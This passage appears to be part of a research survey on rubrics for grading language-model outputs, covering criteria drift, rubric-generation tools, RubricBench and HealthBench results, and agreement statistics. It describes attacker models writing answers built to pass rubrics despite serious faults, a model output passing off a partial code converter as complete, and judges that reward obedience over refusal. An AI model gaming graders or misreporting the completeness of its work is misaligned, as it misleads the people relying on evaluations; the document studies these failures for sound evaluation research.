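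Some apparent drift is just inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one written by a person. The participants didn't know that the human-written idea was the same in both rounds.

Participants' two overall ratings of the same idea agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could confidently call it a real change of opinion. Yet the importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change detectably. People can therefore grade the same thing differently without changing their criteria.

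The repeated idea also helped the researchers check whether the AI ideas had improved. Between the rounds, they tuned an automated judge to the first ratings and used it to select new AI ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the repeated idea's score rose by 0.44 points even though the idea was the same. Without that comparison, the researchers might well have reported a gain. Both shifts are small compared with the noise, and the 0.44 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the study doesn't prove that the tuning failed.

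### Methods that use outputs on purpose

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 make use of drift. The simplest let people revise criteria while they watch the effect. In EvalAssist (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a practitioner tries criteria on a small part of the data, sees an automated judge's verdicts, makes changes, and then applies the criteria to the rest. Fifteen practitioners ran 131 evaluations with it. They made criteria more specific or more general, but they also changed their own grades or switched to a different judge. Any of these changes can increase agreement between person and judge, so agreement alone doesn't show that the criteria improved. The researchers recommend showing users varied tasks so that their criteria don't become too specific.

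iRULER, a writing tool from Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, adds a second rubric for judging the user's rubric. In experiments with 48 people revising texts and 36 people creating rubrics, iRULER led to better texts and better rubrics than simpler tools did. An automated judge scored the results, and the researchers checked its scores against those of human experts. A rubric for rubrics is useful here because it doesn't depend on any particular output. It can catch a vague criterion, though probably not a clear one that is wrong about the subject.

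Attune starts from comparisons. A language model compares pairs of texts, such as patient records, and gives reasons for each choice. Attune merges the reasons into criteria and finds the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons. The user can then correct a score or edit a rule, and Attune rescores everything to fit. Chopra and colleagues compared it with a method that automatically improves a scoring prompt. These are the shares of texts for which each method gave exactly the same score as the human experts:

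| Task | Help given | Improved prompt | Attune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury severity (86 patient records) | One example per score | 46% | 63% |
| Injury severity (86 patient records) | Written guidelines | 78% | 86% |
| Persuasiveness (500 essays) | One example per score | 31% | 43% |
| Persuasiveness (500 essays) | Written guidelines | 41% | 58% |
| Relevance (500 products) | One example per score | 54% | 57% |
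| Relevance (500 products) | Written guidelines | 56% | 62% |

Attune did better in every row. But for both methods and all three tasks, guidelines written in advance helped more than examples. This favors writing criteria first, although one example per score is very little, and the experts probably used the same guidelines when they scored the texts.

Eight domain experts also tried Attune. Most added or deleted a few criteria near the start, then rarely revisited them and spent their time correcting scores instead. Perhaps they had settled on their criteria quickly. They may also have trusted a list that already looked finished, which would be another form of anchoring.

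Other methods derive criteria from feedback that experts give anyway. Many reviewers find it easier to comment on a draft than to state their rules. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026), a model infers a rubric from comments that experts attached to particular passages. It uses the rubric to predict the comments on each passage, compares its predictions with the real comments, and rewrites the criteria that caused errors. An automated judge scored the predictions on new documents from 0 to 10. The average was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after the rewriting, so most of the gain came from the first rubric.

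In seven of the nine tasks, the comments were synthetic and based on an existing rubric, which probably made that rubric easier to recover. The two tasks with real comments had smaller gains, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The researchers also told the model which passage to comment on, so the scores don't show whether the rubric would help anyone find a problem, such as an omission, which has no passage of its own.

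*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) writes a new rubric for each answer after reading it. People compared these rubrics with a fixed checklist on 240 pairs of questions and answers, mostly in mathematics and reasoning. On a five-point scale, the new rubrics scored 3.97 for relevance, against 3.33 for the checklist, and 4.24 against 4.03 for covering the important ways an answer could fail. However, the checklist was the same for every question, so a rubric written from the question alone might have had the same advantage.

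Grading each answer against its own rubric also makes scores hard to compare, since two answers to the same question may be judged by different standards. The method is better suited to feedback. When CriticGen rewrote answers using its own suggestions, GPT-5 rated 73% of them as better and about 7% as worse. These ratings may be too favorable, because GPT-5 had also written the rubrics and suggestions that CriticGen learned from.

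*RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human scores fixed and changes only the wording of the rubric. A model proposes edits aimed at one type of grading error, predicts their effects, and tests the most promising one. The method counts corrections and new errors separately. For example, an edit might fix 6 of 20 wrong decisions but spoil 2 of 80 right ones, and a single accuracy figure would hide the two new errors. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the share of exact matches between GPT-5 mini and the human scores rose from 18.2% to 46.7%, still under half, while the best competing method reached 24.1%.

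The same edit can help or hurt depending on what else is in the rubric. One edit corrected 41 essay scores and spoiled 10 when it followed one earlier change, but corrected 7 and spoiled 23 when it followed another. An evaluator who changes one criterion should therefore retest the whole rubric. RubricWorld avoids drift only in the sense that it treats the human scores as fixed. If those scores are wrong, the rubric will reproduce the mistakes.

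### Which earlier grades must be redone?

When criteria change partway through, the earlier grades may no longer mean the same thing as the later ones. Shankar and colleagues suggest regrading, as teachers do after updating a rubric. With yes/no criteria, the grader can often avoid redoing everything:

| Change to the rubric | Earlier grades to redo |
|---|---|
| New criterion | All outputs, on that criterion only |
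| Stricter criterion | Outputs that passed it |
| Looser criterion | Outputs that failed it |
| Criterion with a different meaning | All outputs, on that criterion only |
| Deleted criterion or new weight | None, but the scores need recalculating |

The two participants who relaxed the rule on proper nouns, for instance, only had to recheck outputs that had failed it, because an output containing only proper nouns passes both versions of the rule.

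This shortcut requires a separate verdict on each criterion. A thumbs down in EvalGen doesn't record which criterion the output failed, so the participants would have had to reread every output they had marked as bad. Several of them asked to grade each criterion separately. One participant also twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't believe was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. Regrading is the better way to stay consistent, and it helps to include some outputs whose grades should not change. If those grades change too, the grader has become stricter or more lenient in general.

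An automated judge can easily regrade everything, but it may not follow the new criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the answer unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain such a large failure. After changing a criterion, an evaluator should read some of the verdicts that ought to have changed.

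Grades can also shift when the criteria stay the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by keeping the judge model and the scale but telling the judge to choose the lower score whenever it is unsure between two. A company that changed its judge's instructions in this way might conclude that its product had got worse. To avoid this mistake, evaluators can regrade a fixed set of old outputs whenever the judge or its instructions change, since any difference in their scores must come from the grading. A new version of the model that writes the outputs, however, may fail in new ways and start the drift again.

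Holding out some outputs helps reduce overfitting. The evaluator sets them aside before anyone reads them, revises the criteria using the others, and then checks whether the final criteria also work on the held-out outputs. This test is fair only once, because if the evaluator revises the criteria again in response to the result, the criteria begin to fit the held-out outputs too. Pu and colleagues therefore use fresh answers in every round.

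They accept an edit only if they can be confident that it fixes at least 80% of the errors it targets and spoils at most 8% of the decisions that were already correct. At 95% confidence for each requirement, even a perfect edit must be tested on at least 14 targeted errors and 36 correct decisions. In their essay experiment, the rule reduced the share of spoiled decisions from 7.8% under a looser test to 3.2%, and agreement with the human scores fell only slightly.

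Held-out outputs from the same model still follow the same patterns as the rest. If none of the model's outputs include a question about allergies, checking a rubric against the held-out ones won't show that it lacks a criterion for allergies. Outputs from a different model might expose the gap, and so might a list of criteria that a dietitian wrote before reading any outputs.

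## Can a model write criteria as good as an expert's?

A model usually can't write criteria as good as an expert's if it has only the prompt to work from. Automated judges choose the better of two outputs far more often with criteria people wrote than with criteria they wrote themselves. Models partly close the gap when they can draw on expert material or test their criteria on bad answers. The apparent size of the gap also depends on how researchers compare the rubrics.

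### Three ways to compare two rubrics

Researchers usually treat the expert rubric as the standard and compare the model-written one with it. They can count how many criteria in each rubric have a counterpart with a similar meaning in the other. They can score the same outputs with both rubrics and measure how closely the scores correlate. They can also check how often each rubric leads a grader to choose the better of two outputs.

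These measures can disagree. Suppose a dietitian and a model each write four equally weighted criteria for the shopper's question about the cereal. Both want an alternative with less sugar and words that a shopper would understand. The dietitian also wants the answer to state correctly that the cereal is high in added sugar and to ask what else the shopper eats. The model instead wants a list of the main ingredients and clear headings. Five invented outputs might score like this:

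| Output | Dietitian's rubric | Model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and well presented, but asks nothing | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| B: correct about sugar and lists ingredients, but suggests no alternative | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| C: easy to read, but says little | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| D: well presented, but calls the cereal low in sugar | 2/4 | 4/4 |
| E: correct and asks a question, but has no headings or ingredients | 4/4 | 2/4 |

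Half of the criteria match. If the researchers score only outputs A, B and C, both rubrics put them in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But someone who uses the model's rubric to choose between D and E will pick the answer that is wrong about the sugar, and the correlation drops to 0.43 when the researchers score all five outputs. The correlation therefore depends on which outputs they score as well as on the rubrics.

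Something similar happened when Dhole trained Qwen3-14B to write rubrics for health questions, rewarding it partly for writing criteria like those of physicians. The trained model's rubrics were closer in meaning to the physicians' than the untrained model's were (0.551 against 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match). But scores from the trained model's rubrics correlated less well with scores from the physicians' rubrics (0.331 against 0.426 for the untrained model).

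Overlap is also hard to measure, because people can reasonably disagree about when two criteria mean the same thing. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had a model match the same generated and expert criteria under several definitions of a match. The overlap score was around 0.5 under a loose definition and as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other.

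### The gap in RubricBench

An evaluator mostly cares about decisions, and these are the main subject of RubricBench, the dataset behind the comparison of human and generated criteria described earlier. It contains 1,147 pairs of outputs, each with a human verdict on which is better. Zhang and colleagues had automated judges choose between the outputs with no rubric, with a rubric that the judge had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. These are the shares of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human verdict:

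| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would score 50%. Except for DeepSeek-V3.2, the judges gained only a few points from writing their own rubrics, whereas the human rubrics added another 22 to 28. GPT-4o mini with a human rubric beat every newer model that used its own rubric.

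Using more compute to write rubrics didn't improve accuracy. When GPT-4o mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many it sampled. Having the models revise their rubrics also made almost no difference. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from the human rubric.

People also did badly with the generated rubrics. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with human rubrics but 61% with rubrics from Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy on these pairs fell from 83% to 54%. The annotators had to follow the rubric they received, and the researchers did not test them without one, so they might have done better by ignoring the generated rubrics.

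The request for code that converts every possible database query shows how a rubric can mislead even a careful grader. One output is presented as a complete converter, but it relies on simple pattern matching and covers only some cases. The other contains code for a defined subset of queries and an explanation that a complete converter is not feasible. The second output wins under the human rubric, but under the generated one this honest answer fails for being incomplete and the misleading one passes. A more careful grader would only apply the wrong criterion more consistently, which is probably why neither better judges nor people could make up for the flaws in the generated rubrics.

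The same literal reading lowered accuracy most on safety prompts. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of these pairs with its own rubrics and on 91.3% with the human ones. In one case, a user asked for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity. The human rubric required a refusal, while the generated rubric rewarded detail.

The prompt used to generate these rubrics instructed the model to check whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives," which may help explain why the model rewarded obedience. But Zhang and colleagues also tried four other methods of generating rubrics, and none did better overall, so the prompt's wording is at most part of the explanation.

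Nine practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields wrote the human criteria in RubricBench. They had experience evaluating language models, but they weren't specialists in the sense that a dietitian or a lawyer is. Their advantage probably came more from working out what the user needed than from professional knowledge. RubricBench therefore can't show how a model's criteria compare with a cardiologist's on a question about heart disease.

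### How much of the gap comes from the choice of pairs?

Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs to be difficult. They started from existing datasets and kept a pair only if the prompt had several stated or unstated requirements, judge models found at least two reasoning errors, or the worse output looked better. An output counted as looking better if it was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, had more elaborate formatting, or sounded more confident.

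The effect is visible in the results without a rubric, where DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o mini were right on only about 40% of pairs. That is worse than guessing, so something must consistently point them to the wrong answer. In ordinary use, the answer that looks better often is better, so a mediocre rubric does less harm and the gap is probably smaller.

Other datasets give a rough idea of how much smaller the gap would be without this filter. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested generated rubrics on nine unfiltered sets of pairs that are also hard. Judges using rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt picked the better output about 70% of the time. If human rubrics brought judges to 85% on those sets, as they did on RubricBench, the gap would be about 15 points. That is only a guess, since the researchers did not test human rubrics there.

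The filter can't account for the whole gap, because the judges saw the same pairs in every condition and only the rubric changed. A rubric should also help most when the worse answer looks better, since a grader hardly needs one when the better answer is obvious.

The human rubrics had another advantage, because several people worked on each one and the researchers then checked some of them against sample outputs to make sure they separated good from bad. The models usually wrote theirs in one go. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics for each prompt and refine the best one in several stages, but accuracy on RubricBench was still only 59.8%. That figure is slightly inflated because it leaves out pairs to which the rubric gave nearly equal scores.

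### Judges that misapply a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, most of the judges reached only about 85%. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, since people don't always agree on which answer is better. Others occurred because the judge did not follow a correct rubric.

In one case, a programmer needed complete replacement code. The judge wrote that output B failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, the rubric required a screenplay about a real National Football League quarterback. One output invented the player, and the other featured a real college football player and was not a screenplay. The judge noted that both failed the requirement for a real professional player, then picked the one that met four of the five criteria.

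In a third pair, about drinking enough water, both responses met every criterion. The judge made up another criterion to choose a winner instead of declaring a tie. For the database request, a judge using the human rubric preferred code that compiled over code that didn't, even though the compiling code had only comments where the conversion should have been.

These mistakes are easier to fix than a bad rubric. A gate for essential criteria would have stopped the judge from choosing the incomplete code, and letting it declare a tie would have dealt with the question about water. But writing better criteria seems to matter more. On the 100 pairs that people also judged, Gemini gained 29 points from human rubrics, and replacing Gemini with a human judge added nine more.

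### What happens when an answer changes?

The models in RubricBench are no longer the newest, and choosing between two finished answers is only one use for a rubric. Developers also use rubrics to notice when a product gets worse and to improve it. In October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues tested these uses separately by deliberately changing answers.

In one experiment, GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 questions from HealthBench, which come with physicians' rubrics. Three other models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Anthropic's Opus 5, each wrote a rubric for every question without seeing an answer. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its answers, changing as little as possible, so that they passed every criterion in one of the two rubrics being compared, or failed every one. An automated judge scored the edited answers with the other rubric. If two rubrics measure the same thing, an edit aimed at one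 should also change the score on the other.

The researchers call this interventional transfer. It has one formula for edits that improve an answer and another for edits that make it worse:

improvement transfer = (criteria passed after − criteria passed before) / criteria failed before

decline transfer = (criteria failed after − criteria failed before) / criteria passed before

The formulas count only criteria from the rubric that the edit did not target, and the researchers sum these counts over all the questions before dividing. Suppose an answer passes six of a physician's ten criteria. The model edits it to satisfy a generated rubric, and it now passes seven. It has gained one of the four criteria it had failed, so the improvement transfer is 1/4, or 0.25. If the model instead edits the original answer to fail the generated rubric, and it then passes only two of the physician's criteria,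 it has lost four of the six it had passed, so the decline transfer is 4/6, or 0.67.

| Edit | Result on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail the whole generated rubric | Answers lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had passed |
| Fail the whole expert rubric | Answers lost 40% to 65% of the generated criteria they had passed |
| Pass the whole generated rubric | Answers gained 11% of the missing expert criteria with Opus 5's rubrics, and no significant share with the other two |
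| Pass the whole expert rubric | Answers gained a significant share of the missing generated criteria only with Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |

Answers that got worse by one rubric also got worse by the other. But when answers improved by a generated rubric, their scores on the physicians' rubric barely changed, even though the answers had grown by 46% on average.

The likely reason is that a strong model's answers already contain the basics, which both rubrics include. If a new version of a product stopped telling people with chest pain to seek help, it would lose points on either rubric. But the physician's rubric and the model's mostly differ on what the answers still lack. For the cereal question, an output could gain points on the model's rubric by adding headings and a list of ingredients, but the dietitian would not consider it any better.

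Edits that targeted one criterion at a time support this explanation. When GPT-5.6-Terra changed an answer so that it passed a generated criterion it had previously failed, at least one expert criterion improved in only 13% to 18% of cases. When the model changed an answer so that it failed a generated criterion it had previously passed, at least one expert criterion got worse in 43% to 53% of cases.

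This suggests that a drop in a generated rubric's score is a fairly good warning sign, while a rise means little until someone has checked it against expert criteria. The more familiar measures, overlap and correlation, didn't reveal that drops were more reliable than rises. All three models' rubrics had similar, middling results on both measures.

The figures may overstate how reliable this warning sign is. The edits that made answers fail a whole generated rubric were supposed to be minimal, but they cut the answers to 42% of their original length on average. An answer that loses more than half its text will fail many criteria in any rubric. A comparison with random cuts of the same length would have shown how much of the decline came from the shortening alone. The edits for single criteria are more convincing because they left the answers at 92% of their length, though they still changed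 more words to make an answer fail than to make it pass. The pattern also did not hold for answers from Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

The physicians' rubrics are not a perfect standard either. Answers that satisfied them gained little on the generated rubrics, so each set left out criteria the other contained, and some of the models' additional criteria may have been worthwhile. Skalnes and colleagues also repeated a test from Dhole in which a physician's answer should score higher than a deliberately bad one. The physicians' rubrics gave the physician's answer the higher score only about 60% of the time.

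Evidence from training is more encouraging. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions, using scores from generated rubrics as the reward. On 500 other questions, the model's answers scored 20.5% higher against the physicians' rubrics than before the training.

The two results may be compatible. Qwen3.5-9B is small and probably still missed many of the basics, so it could improve more from criteria that physicians and models share. The rubrics also drew on more information, because the model that wrote them had seen example answers, including some by people with medical expertise. A generated rubric may therefore help train a weak model but do little for one that already does most of what the rubric requires.

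### Giving the model expert material

Several methods try to give the model information that the prompt lacks. RubricRAG, from Dhole, finds the 20 most similar questions in a collection with expert rubrics and shows the model those rubrics as examples, without further training. With these examples, Qwen3-14B's rubrics missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%, and the correlation between their scores and those from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.426 to 0.545. Random examples raised the correlation only to 0.466, so part of the gain came from choosing similar questions.

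In one question, a woman in labor at a small rural health post that can't perform surgery asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians wanted the answer to say that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer and to explain what to do about heavy bleeding in the meantime. They took off points for suggesting maneuvers she can't perform on herself. Without examples, the model's criteria mostly covered transfer and warning signs in general terms. With examples, it added criteria on preparing for transport and on care while waiting, but also one about having a birth plan, which is of little use to someone already in labor.

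Five of the ten criteria in the rubric without examples also had a more basic mistake. They described good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency, but had negative points, so a judge that applied them literally would penalize a good answer. If this was common, it would help explain why answers averaged −0.035 on these rubrics but 0.366 on the physicians' rubrics. With random examples the average was 0.397, so part of what the model learned from examples was how to fill in a rubric.

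RubricRAG also made the rubrics more repetitive. For the woman in labor, the model wrote one criterion rewarding advice to transfer and another penalizing its absence, which counts the same thing twice. The method also needs expert-written rubrics for similar questions, so it can extend existing expert work to more questions but doesn't help in a field that has none.

A model can look up the subject matter instead. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches trusted medical sources and breaks the results into single facts. Separately, the system works out what the user wants and which details are missing from the question. It then writes a rubric from both and checks the draft for gaps and unsupported criteria.

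On 254 HealthBench conversations, its rubrics covered 50.2% of what the physicians had required, compared with about 41% for rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone. On a Chinese medical test, the figures were 31.9% and about 29%. When a single error was planted in an answer, such as a missing warning or a changed level of urgency, its rubrics scored the sound answer higher 7.8 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's did. Edits based on its rubrics improved the quality of answers by 9.2%.

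Even so, the system missed half of the physicians' requirements on one test and two thirds on the other. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, they found that the part that analyzed the user's needs helped coverage most consistently, more so than the parts that supplied or checked medical facts. This fits the findings of RubricBench and the nutrition study, where the models' criteria also fell short because they overlooked what the user had left out.

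### Testing a rubric against bad answers

Another approach is to look for answers that a rubric should fail but doesn't. Yang and colleagues give a simple example. A rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such loopholes before anyone uses the rubric:

1. A model writes a rubric from the prompt.
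2. An attacker model writes an answer that is meant to pass every criterion despite a serious fault.
3. One judge checks that the answer does pass, and another confirms that the fault is real and important.
4. A repair model changes the rubric so that the bad answer fails.
5. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

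The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three attempts without a change. On the nine sets of pairs, the repaired rubrics led to the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written straight from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric on one group of tests), so the gain came from sharper criteria rather than longer lists.

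The attacker had to write actual bad answers for the repairs to help much. When it only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%, barely better than without any repairs. As in criteria drift, reading an actual output reveals what a rubric lacks. But these outputs are known to be bad, so there is less risk of lowering the standard to suit them.

RubricArmor relies on models to decide which faults are serious, and their mistakes end up in the rubric. A fault that no model recognizes will never lead to a repair. Six of the nine sets consist of knowledge, reasoning, math or coding tasks, where faults are easier to confirm than in dietary advice. Yang and colleagues did not compare the repaired rubrics with expert ones, so their results show an improvement over other generated rubrics but not how far the repaired rubrics still fall short of expert ones.

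Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI did make that comparison. Their system, Rubricon, starts with sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. A model drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one on which the strong model's pass rate is highest relative to the weak model's. It then adds criteria from several sources, including the unused drafts, deliberately bad answers, and answers that satisfy the current rubric but leave something out. Finally, it removes criteria that favor the weak model's answers or that an evasive answer could pass.

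The researchers used the rubrics to score eight models' answers to questions in finance, law, consulting, physics, health and everyday consumer matters, then calculated how well the resulting rankings correlated with those from expert rubrics. The correlation was 0.359 for an average first draft, 0.408 after one round of changes and 0.428 after a second. The best competing method reached 0.393. As with RubricArmor, bad answers were the most useful input. Adding criteria based on them raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.388, more than any other step in the first round.

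A correlation of 0.428 is still low, but 1 would be an unfair target because experts' rubrics don't rank outputs identically either. In Shah and colleagues' study of clinical notes, the correlation between two clinicians was about 0.5 for most versions of the system. Their measure usually gives lower values than the one used for Rubricon, so the real difference is probably larger than it looks. The comparison is loose because the tasks also differed.

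Rubricon also had help from experts on some of the tests. For finance and law, it received their step-by-step reasoning and had its highest correlation, 0.516. For health, it received human-written example answers, but the correlation was only 0.388. The filter may also introduce a bias, because it assumes the stronger model gives better answers. If the stronger model tends to explain everything to a student who only wanted a hint, the filter could delete the criterion that would catch this. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the rubrics.

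### Turning an expert's answer into criteria

Human graders gave model-written criteria their strongest endorsement in a study where the model did not have to decide what a good answer should contain. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 615 questions based on 238 business school cases. Each question, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant but uncooperative doctor, came with a solution that experts had written for instructors. The researchers used an automated process to turn each solution into a checklist.

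Three people with experience grading at business schools then checked the results. For each question, they wrote their own rubric and graded a model's answer before seeing the automatic rubric and grade. On the ten assignments that all three graded, they rated every automatic rubric and 96% of the automatic grades as acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of cases, they preferred the automatic grade to their own or considered it equivalent.

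Ten assignments is a very small sample, and "mainly acceptable" is a low standard. A grader may well accept a finished checklist without noticing what it lacks, just as the experts who tried Attune rarely revisited its list of criteria. The automatic scores also correlated only at 0.54 with the graders' scores, partly because the three graders often gave the same answer different scores.

Still, the contrast with RubricBench is large, and the expert solutions probably explain much of it. An expert had already decided what mattered, and the model only had to divide the solution into separate statements, which models seem to do well. An expert who has no time to write criteria could therefore write one good answer and leave the checklist to a model.

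This works less well for questions with several good answers, because a checklist based on one solution can penalize an equally sound alternative. It also doesn't catch false statements about things the solution never mentions. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their judge checks only the listed criteria, so an answer could meet them all and still contain an invented sales figure.

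## Who should grade the outputs?

A current language model can apply a precisely worded criterion almost as consistently as an expert. Criteria that require professional judgment are harder to grade, and even experts often disagree about them. Lay raters can tell whether an answer is clear and useful to them, but they miss many faults that an expert would notice. The best grader therefore depends on the criterion, and one evaluation may need all three kinds of grader.

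### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders agree. It is misleading when nearly every output passes. Suppose a dietitian and an automated judge check 100 answers against the criterion "Contains no invented nutrition figures" (these numbers are made up):

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian: pass | 85 | 5 |
| Dietitian: fail | 7 | 3 |

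The dietitian failed 10 of the 100 answers, and the judge also failed only three of those. The two still agree on 88 answers overall, but that is fewer than the 90 they would agree on if the judge passed every answer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The dietitian passes 90% of the answers and the judge 92%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of the answers and both would fail 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8%, so chance agreement is 83.6%. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The dietitian and the judge agree on 88% of the answers, so their kappa is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.27, compared with 0 for the judge that passes everything.

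High agreement can come with a low kappa in real data too. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared a program's ratings of 29 health web pages with people's. On whether a page presents itself as a supplement to seeing a doctor, the program and the people agreed 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.26 because most pages passed. On authorship, they agreed 90% of the time and kappa was 0.75.

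Sensitivity and specificity distinguish missed faults from false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real faults a judge catches (3 of 10 in the example), and specificity is the share of sound outputs it passes (85 of 90). Some researchers instead use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of outputs on which both graders gave it, divided by the sum of the times each grader gave it. In the example, F1 is 170/182 = 0.93 for passes and 6/18 = 0.33 for fails, so macro-F1 is 0.63. For scores on a scale, weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation give some credit for near misses.

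None of these measures has a universal pass mark, because the best possible score depends on how often experts agree with each other. If two dietitians give the same verdict on 75% of outputs, a judge has to contradict one of them on each of the rest, so even a perfect judge could agree with them at most 87.5% of the time on average. A judge that scores 75% agrees with the dietitians as often as they agree with each other, though the score looks poor on its own.

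*GDPval* (2025), a test of professional work, measures agreement between experts in the same way as agreement between an expert and the judge. Graders give 1 if they prefer the model's work, 0 if they prefer a person's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so they half agree if one scores a tie and the other has a preference. The researchers average this separately for each kind of pair.

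### How HealthBench grades medical answers

OpenAI released HealthBench, the medical test mentioned earlier, in 2025. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, describes how it was made. Physicians listed situations that come up in health conversations, and a language model turned these into most of the test's conversations. The rest came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from health questions often searched on Google. The developers filtered out unrealistic or inconsistent conversations, and physicians from 60 countries then wrote criteria for each remaining one.

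Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli and colleagues give two examples: an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. In the part of HealthBench they used, about 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

GPT-4.1 grades each answer one criterion at a time. It receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. When Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI summaries above Google's search results, the summaries earned 38.2% of the available points.

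OpenAI checked its judge, GPT-4.1, by having physicians grade answers against 34 criteria that recur across conversations, such as whether an answer sends someone to emergency care when necessary. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts and that GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against them was 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 cases. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against each other.

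GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. The physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always said "met" would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. But the check covers only the 34 shared criteria. Of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85% were each written for a single conversation. GPT-4.1 may grade those better, since many name a definite fact, or worse, since some require more medical knowledge.

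### Medical benchmarks of 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers questions that clinicians ask. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for medical staff, describes how 190 physicians helped reduce 15,079 candidate examples to 525. One physician wrote each conversation and its rubric, another reviewed them, and a final stage settled remaining doubts. GPT-5.4 grades the responses. For comparison, specialists wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI.

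GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians, scored 59.0, while the specialists scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The model that wrote the best-scoring answers was also the judge.

Favoritism probably doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a separate comparison in which a panel of physicians rated answers from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above answers written by other physicians. OpenAI ran this comparison too, but without an automated judge.

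Doctors' answers also scored low on doctors' rubrics in a test from another company. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had physicians answer 285 cases for *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark, and had other physicians grade the answers against 30 criteria per case. The answers met 34% of the criteria on average. The cases were hard, because the researchers had kept only those on which models scored 50% or less. Still, physicians seem to ask for more in a rubric than they would write in an answer. A model that beats doctors on such a rubric may be more thorough without being better at medicine.

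### Experts against GPT-4 in 2024

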